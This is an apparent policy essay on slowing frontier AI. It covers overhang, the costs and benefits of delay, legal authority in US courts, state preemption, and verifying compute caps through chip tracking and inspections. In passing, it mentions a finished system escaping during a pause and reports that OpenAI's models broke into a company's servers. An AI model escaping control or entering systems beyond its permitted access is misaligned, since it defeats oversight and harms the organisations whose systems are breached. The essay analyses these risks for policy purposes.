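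Opponents most often object that these measures would reduce the American lead over China. If American developers alone made no progress for eight months and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead would be gone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads in AI don't last long anyway, which would make this one less worth protecting. The Institute for Progress wants to extend the lead before giving up any of it, and says in an October report that existing federal powers could double it by the end of 2027. A reader of the essay on Noahpinion objected that extending the lead could mean speeding up the research the plan is supposed to restrain. This is partly a misunderstanding, since many of the proposed steps would hold China back, such as tighter chip controls, action against distillation and protection against theft. But the plan also calls for more American power plants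 and data centres.

### The jump when limits lift

A pause can delay progress that then arrives all at once when the pause ends, a problem known as overhang. Suppose a law caps training runs for two years while factories keep producing chips. In that time, algorithms improve ninefold and the available hardware grows 16-fold. When the cap ends, developers can use both gains, and effective compute soon reaches 144 times its old level, the same as if there had been no cap. Bostrom adds that the world would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

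This is a serious objection to a cap that ends suddenly. It is weaker if officials raise the cap by a fixed amount each year, or if the law also limits chip production, because then no stockpile builds up. Developers who can't use large clusters for training may also buy fewer chips. The objection hardly applies to waiting periods, since at fourfold growth a year, hardware increases by only about 40% in 90 days.

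### How much safer would a year have to make the world?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk from AI arises within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

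The break-even point for a year's delay is its cost per person divided by the same $10 million value. This is the smallest fall in the chance of catastrophe (here, the death of everyone alive) that would justify the delay. Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost, so the first two rows of the table use an assumed one, with income at $90,000 a person. The last two rows measure lost life instead of lost income, and use an assumed 10% chance of catastrophe without the delay.

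| Assumed cost of a year's delay | Fall in the chance of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|
| 5% of a year's income ($4,500) | 0.045 percentage points |
| 50% of a year's income ($45,000) | 0.45 points |
| Every death that year, at today's death rate | About 0.6 points |
| Every death that year, at the death rate in Bostrom's model | About 2.2 points |

The last two rows use Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence, if it goes well, would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. On that assumption, each person who dies during the delay loses more than a thousand years of life. Bostrom's model uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. But he also gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The model therefore overstates the loss of life from a short delay about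 threefold.

Whether a year of delay could pass these tests depends on the starting risk and how much the year's work reduces it. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a year of safety research removes a tenth of that, the risk falls by one percentage point, which is enough for every row but the last. If the chance is 1%, the same research reduces it by only 0.1 percentage points, which is enough only for the first row. A delay would also cost more than the first row suggests if AI permanently raised economic growth, because people would be poorer in every later year.

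An earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), helps explain why the rows about lives are harder to beat. As people grow richer, extra income adds less to their welfare, so growth alone justifies only small risks of extinction. Longer lives are measured in the same units as the risk, so they can justify much larger risks. The detailed results are fragile, however. A forum post, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds pauses to this model, and according to a correction in the post, its original code missed cases in which a pause was worthwhile.

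### Fast first, slow later?

Bostrom's simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If only the expected years of life for people now alive count, launching is better unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years equals about 40 expected years, roughly what people would have left without it. When he allows for delay, the best wait is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting does little to reduce the risk.

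He favours moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before deploying it, because he thinks researchers learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. If he is right, a waiting period after training is better timed than a cap that prevents the system from being trained. But someone has to recognise when to pause, and a finished system can be stolen or escape during the pause.

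Bostrom's conclusions depend heavily on whose interests count. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that counting healthy life-years leaves out existing people's wishes for their children to live happily and for the world not to end. Others said that ignoring future generations settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he was working out one moral view and did not endorse it as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that the acceleration Bostrom's paper mostly favours is abhorrent in present circumstances. Giving real weight to future people would justify a far longer delay than Bostrom's figures suggest.

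Delay can also increase risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that stagnation is dangerous if risky technologies already exist. Growth can produce remedies sooner and make societies rich enough to pay for safety, so the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

### Preparing without slowing

In August 2026 Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress set out five tests for policies that governments could adopt now and not regret later. A policy should:

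- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating powers that someone is likely to misuse.

Incident reporting passes these tests fairly easily, but a hardware freeze clearly fails the third. A waiting period comes closer, because its burden is greatest when new models really do speed up research, though it would fail the fourth if one country imposed it alone. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They also warn that without better ways to verify compliance, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing. By some optimistic counts, barely 50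 people worldwide work on such verification.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy regulation for now but spending "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on the government's ability to regulate later. They reject early bans because governments predict technology badly, citing a 1992 law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made obsolete. They also reject leaving everything to the market, since nobody would do that with nuclear weapons. They think even a policy with a 95% chance of being useless is worth pursuing if it might improve how the most important invention in history turns out.

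That last argument could equally support a pause. Winter and Bullock avoid this conclusion by treating lost innovation as the only cost that isn't negligible, so the dispute again depends on the break-even figures. Their timetable is also a problem, because they say that building capable institutions takes years, while in the simple model the thousandfold gain takes 2.8 years with slow algorithms and 15 months with fast ones. Someone who accepts their case for preparation may therefore also want some delay to allow time for it. Winter and Bullock would answer that slowing democracies leaves the research to authoritarian states.

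### What would the time have to be used for?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which some risk continues, for example from existing AI systems. Suppose that risk starts at 0.1% a month, and safety research reduces both it and all later risk by about 5% a month. A 12-month pause then adds about 0.9% of risk and cuts later risk by 45%, so it is worthwhile if later risk would otherwise exceed 2%. Without useful safety research, the pause adds 1.2% of risk and does not reduce later risk.

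A law that only freezes hardware does not ensure that anyone does this research. Engineers could instead spend the time improving algorithms, which would shorten the delay. The incentives that Fist and Khan propose could steer those engineers and their chips toward safer work. This could redirect a lot of computing power, since by their account leading companies now use more of it to develop new models than to serve the public.

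Different tasks also need different amounts of time. In August, Fist and Khan estimated that Chinese organisations could be widely using a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left American defenders about four months to prepare. Another ninety days would help a software team that already had a list of flaws to fix, but would be much too short to build the verification data centres or the reserves of protective equipment against engineered pandemics that Fist and Khan also recommend. A government that wanted those ready in time would have to start on them before any pause began.

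## Would the rules survive in court and hold across borders?

The delays estimated so far assume that a rule takes effect and that everyone obeys it. A company in the United States would probably sue over a rule that seriously slowed it, and a judge could suspend the rule during the case. A developer in China could ignore the rule.

### What existing law allows

No statute gives a federal agency general power over how companies build AI, so a president who wanted to slow frontier AI without Congress would have to stretch laws written for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI concluded in a memorandum that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers could support parts of one.

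The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Biden used its information-gathering section to make developers report their largest training runs. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act to boost production, not restrict it. The Institute finds that objection weak against a reporting duty, but it is much stronger against a cap. In theory a president could allot scarce AI chips only to companies that accept limits, but no president has allocated goods under the Act since the Cold War. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the risk of losing in court is too high to base AI regulation on the Act.

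A less familiar section of the Act could help companies that want to slow down together. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreements. The Institute suggests that such an agreement could set a pace for the growth of training runs. If the president is willing to approve one, the labs may not need the new antitrust exemption that Amodei requested. Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act, but this section is permanent.

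Export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, but their legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). The department's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether anything was exported, since a customer receives answers to prompts, not the model's weights. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) takes the bill as a sign that members thought the department lacked this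 power. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later, so a court may never rule on whether the order was legal.

Export law does even less to restrict domestic training. An American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas exports nothing. An export control on the weights would mainly keep the company's foreign employees from accessing them, and Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees may be the people who could fix the safety problem.

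Regulators could use consumer protection law to enforce companies' promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against Anthropic if the company secretly broke its public promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in research. The FTC would find it much harder to impose a wait on a company that had made no such promise.

The TikTok cases suggest that restrictions hold up much better in court when Congress has specifically authorized them. In 2020 Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app under a law on economic emergencies, but federal judges blocked him, partly because that law exempts "informational materials". In 2024 Congress passed a statute requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute in January 2025.

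### Speech, clear authority and fair procedure

Even a new statute has to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech and may protect some software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that made him get a licence before publishing an encryption program. Federal judges in California accepted that his source code was speech, because programmers read code to exchange ideas. But an appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are more like object code, while training methods that engineers write down and discuss are more like Bernstein's program. The Supreme Court has never ruled on either. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights count as speech.

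Limits on research would be the hardest to defend. American courts strongly disfavour prior restraints, which are orders that block something before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint. One justice wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The MIRI draft treaty might ban a paper on how to train a network with a third less compute, but a prior restraint on such a paper would be very unlikely to meet the courts' standard.

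A licence to release a model has a better chance in court. Mark and Scher say a licence that affects speech needs clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and that the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these requirements. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce must justify it at an expedited hearing if the developer asks for one.

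The current federal review of models before release does worse, because its criteria are secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review and keeping only the tests secret. Export officials did this for decades with encryption, publishing key lengths that let companies determine whether the rules covered their products.

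A compute cap applies regardless of what a model produces, so judges would probably treat it more leniently than a rule about content. Opponents could still argue that it stops people from making a tool for speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of large newspapers, and a cap would also affect only a few companies.

Reporting duties raise the opposite problem, since they make companies speak. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The court objected that the law required companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A duty to report confidentially that a model entered someone's server is therefore much more likely to survive a court challenge than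 a duty to publish views on the risk of a catastrophe.

Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear words from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under a vague phrase in an old law. The doctrine is a serious threat to a cap based on the Defense Production Act, but a much smaller threat to one that Congress writes into a new statute. That statute should say explicitly whether officials may lower the cap later.

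Due process requires fair warning and a chance to be heard. A company can tell whether it complies with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but not whether it complies with the Sanders–Casar ban on any trait that could lead to superintelligence. Courts can throw out criminal laws that are too vague to follow.

| Objection | Against a cap | Against a licence | Against a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Moderate | Moderate, but weaker with clear standards and quick appeals | Weak for facts, stronger for published opinions |
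| Major questions | Strong under an old statute, weak under a clear new one | The same | Fairly weak, since existing law lets officials collect information |
| Due process | Weak if the limit is a number | Moderate if officials can refuse without reasons | Weak if the law defines an incident clearly |

These ratings are predictions about cases that nobody has argued yet. Mark and Scher are sympathetic to restricting AI, and Scher helped write the MIRI draft treaty, so their warnings about research limits deserve some weight.

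### A federal floor or a federal ceiling?

Congress can also override the states, and the dispute over preemption has held up federal AI law for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. But Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that an executive order can't cancel a state law.

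The proposal from Obernolte and Trahan has changed twice:

- The June 2026 draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models for three years.
- The July version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.
- Trahan's November revision would override state laws in those areas only if they are weaker than the federal one.

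The July clause doesn't mention caps or waiting periods. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, could therefore have tried to impose a 90-day wait on them. The companies would surely have argued that it conflicted with the federal scheme or burdened interstate commerce. The June draft would have ruled out such a wait.

Supporters of one national rule have a reasonable case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that frontier models are plainly interstate commerce and a matter of national security (quoted by thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association says that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument applies better to chatbot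 and privacy laws than to frontier safety laws, since a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute affects hardly any small businesses. The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes.

Opponents fear that Congress will set a weak rule and then leave it alone. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought its preemption would make it harmful on balance.

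The November wording resolves most of this objection but will be harder to apply. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours and also covers harmless incidents. A court would have to decide whether the state's rule, with its shorter deadline but narrower scope, is "more protective".

Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes in November and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. They also couldn't override a veto without Republican help.

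### Who would enforce the rules?

Mark and Scher describe ordinary rulemaking for a major rule as up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP to train at the start of that period would need about 2.2 × 10^25 by the end. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days for its main rules, so they would need faster review. Congress can grant exemptions from these steps, and an agency can skip public comment if it shows good cause.

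Money is a more manageable problem. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, enough to pay 250 people $400,000 each, roughly what Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, with nothing left for computers. The FRONTIER Act would move much of the work to private assessors, who could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether those assessors were independent of the industry.

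Officials also have to be willing to enforce the law, because courts will rarely force them to. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok statute, Trump put off enforcing it for about a year. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the chip buyer in Singapore, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to halt a model, though the department also promotes American exports.

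### The fear of slowing alone

Two governments might both prefer a slower race and still keep racing. Suppose American leaders value the possible outcomes as follows, on an arbitrary scale, and Chinese leaders value theirs in the same way.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States slows | 4 | 0 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both slow, but a country that slows alone gets its worst outcome. With these payoffs, the United States should slow only if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If each side thinks the other is only 50% likely to slow, both race, and each gets 2 instead of 4.

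Now suppose each side has an 80% chance of catching the other cheating early enough to resume the race without losing ground. Cheating then brings less advantage, and misplaced trust does less harm. The United States should slow down if it sees at least an 18% chance that China will do the same.

Some leaders may value racing alone above mutual restraint, say at 5. They would always race without checks, but if the chance of catching a cheat in time exceeds one in three, restraint becomes their better response to the other side's restraint. Verification can therefore be imperfect, but it must be quick, because a warning is of little use once the other side has trained the forbidden model.

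To give that warning, inspectors would need to know that declared data centres are following the rules, that new chips go only to declared data centres, and that nobody has a hidden site large enough to matter.

### Finding undeclared chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses these three tasks to compare eight proposed agreements and verification plans. Koopmanschap co-wrote one of the eight, and the others include the MIRI draft treaty and Aguirre's plan. The proposals overlap a great deal. Seven call for on-site inspectors and seven for a register of chip locations. Six call for short-notice inspections, six for tracking chip production, and six for satellite monitoring.

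The proposals cover hidden sites the least. Aguirre's plan and the one Koopmanschap worked on include none of the study's listed methods for finding them. The proposals also include few measures to keep new chips from unauthorized users, and only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading.

The researchers expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even if dangerous training eventually needs far fewer chips. Inspectors can switch off a declared site as a last resort, and only a few companies make the crucial parts of new chips. Hidden sites, however, get harder to find as they shrink. The table combines the researchers' findings on visibility with the time each site would need to exceed two of the proposed caps, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip.

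| Hidden H100s | How visible the site is | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's cap) | Time to 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually spot the cooling equipment | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | The cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 790 years |

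Inspectors could probably verify a cap of 10^27 FLOP today, since breaking it within a year would take a site that is very hard to hide, but they could not verify a cap of 10^24 by searching for sites. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, within two years a developer could get the capability of a 10^27 FLOP model from 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 hidden chips would reach in 29 days. Governments would then have to choose between a cap they could verify and a lower one that still limited that capability.

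Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would limit the largest possible hidden cluster to about a million chips, which is still worryingly large.

The visibility estimates come from a single open study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not whether China would admit American inspectors or what either government would do after catching the other breaking the rules.

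### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while each other's inspectors watched. For 13 years, each side also stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia for years of building a banned missile. Inspection had worked well for missiles that both sides declared, but the American accusations did not get Russia to give up the suspected missile.

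The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

Missiles are large and have no civilian use, while a germ laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips is as conspicuous as a missile factory, but it has civilian uses, so inspectors must check what the chips are doing as well as count them. A cluster of 100 chips is more like the germ laboratory, since it is harder to spot and also has civilian uses.

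### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In its March 2026 proposals to Congress, the Trump administration opposed creating any new body to write general rules for AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The administration has both tightened and loosened controls on China. It restricted the rental of overseas chips in November, but by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China, Lau and colleagues report.

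China regulates AI at release. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to register it and pass a security assessment. China also published a plan for global AI governance in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. These proposals emphasize common standards and wider access to AI rather than limits on training.

At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but not on any limit. If they ever discuss one, they will probably disagree about its form. A freeze on each country's total hardware would preserve the American advantage in chips, so China would have reason to reject it even if it trusted the inspectors. An equal cap on each model would remove much of that advantage.

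### What can one country do alone?

Opponents of slowing often say that no rule can work without China, which is largely true of a long halt. A hardware freeze that delayed American developers by 3.5 years would erase their lead of about eight months over Chinese developers, unless Chinese progress depended on copying American models much more than the evidence suggests.

A waiting period is a borderline case for a country acting alone. With slow algorithmic progress, a 90-day wait after each new model would use up almost all of the country's lead over China if China kept its pace, while a 14-day wait would use up little of it. The country could adopt the 90-day wait for one or two generations of models and drop it if China didn't respond. This would also show China what mutual restraint might look like.

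The claim is wrong about most other measures. OpenAI's models broke into an American company's servers, so better isolation and faster reporting would have protected Americans whatever China did. Protecting whistleblowers helps a government enforce its own laws. Guarding model weights against theft makes it harder for China to catch up, which gives American developers more room to slow down.

The United States and its allies can also limit hardware without China's consent. Chipmakers depend on ASML's machines, and they get nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need from two South Korean companies and one American one. Restrictions on these suppliers would slow training in many countries at once, though they would encourage China to build its own supply chain faster.

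### Models anyone can already download

Inspectors can't enforce rules on every copy of a model whose weights have been published. People in many countries have copies on private machines, and 16 H100s are enough to run the largest of these models. A government could order hosting sites to take a model down, forbid cloud companies to run it for customers, or watch large clusters for attempts to train it further. These steps would make misuse less convenient, but they wouldn't stop someone who had saved a copy from running it on their own hardware.

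Export rules offer little help here because they generally exempt software that its maker has already published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The exemption can also encourage publication. President Biden's short-lived rule on exporting model weights exempted open ones, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave other countries a reason to favour open models, an area where China was strong.

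A ban on downloading Chinese models would also raise the free speech question. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, ruling that they had a right to receive it. If weights count as speech, people who want to download a Chinese model could claim the same right.

The best time to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights. A licence could require the developer to test whether users can easily remove the model's safeguards, and to withhold the weights if they can. The US could impose this requirement on Meta, but only China could impose it on DeepSeek or Moonshot, so an American rule on its own would mainly lead people to download Chinese open models instead of American ones.
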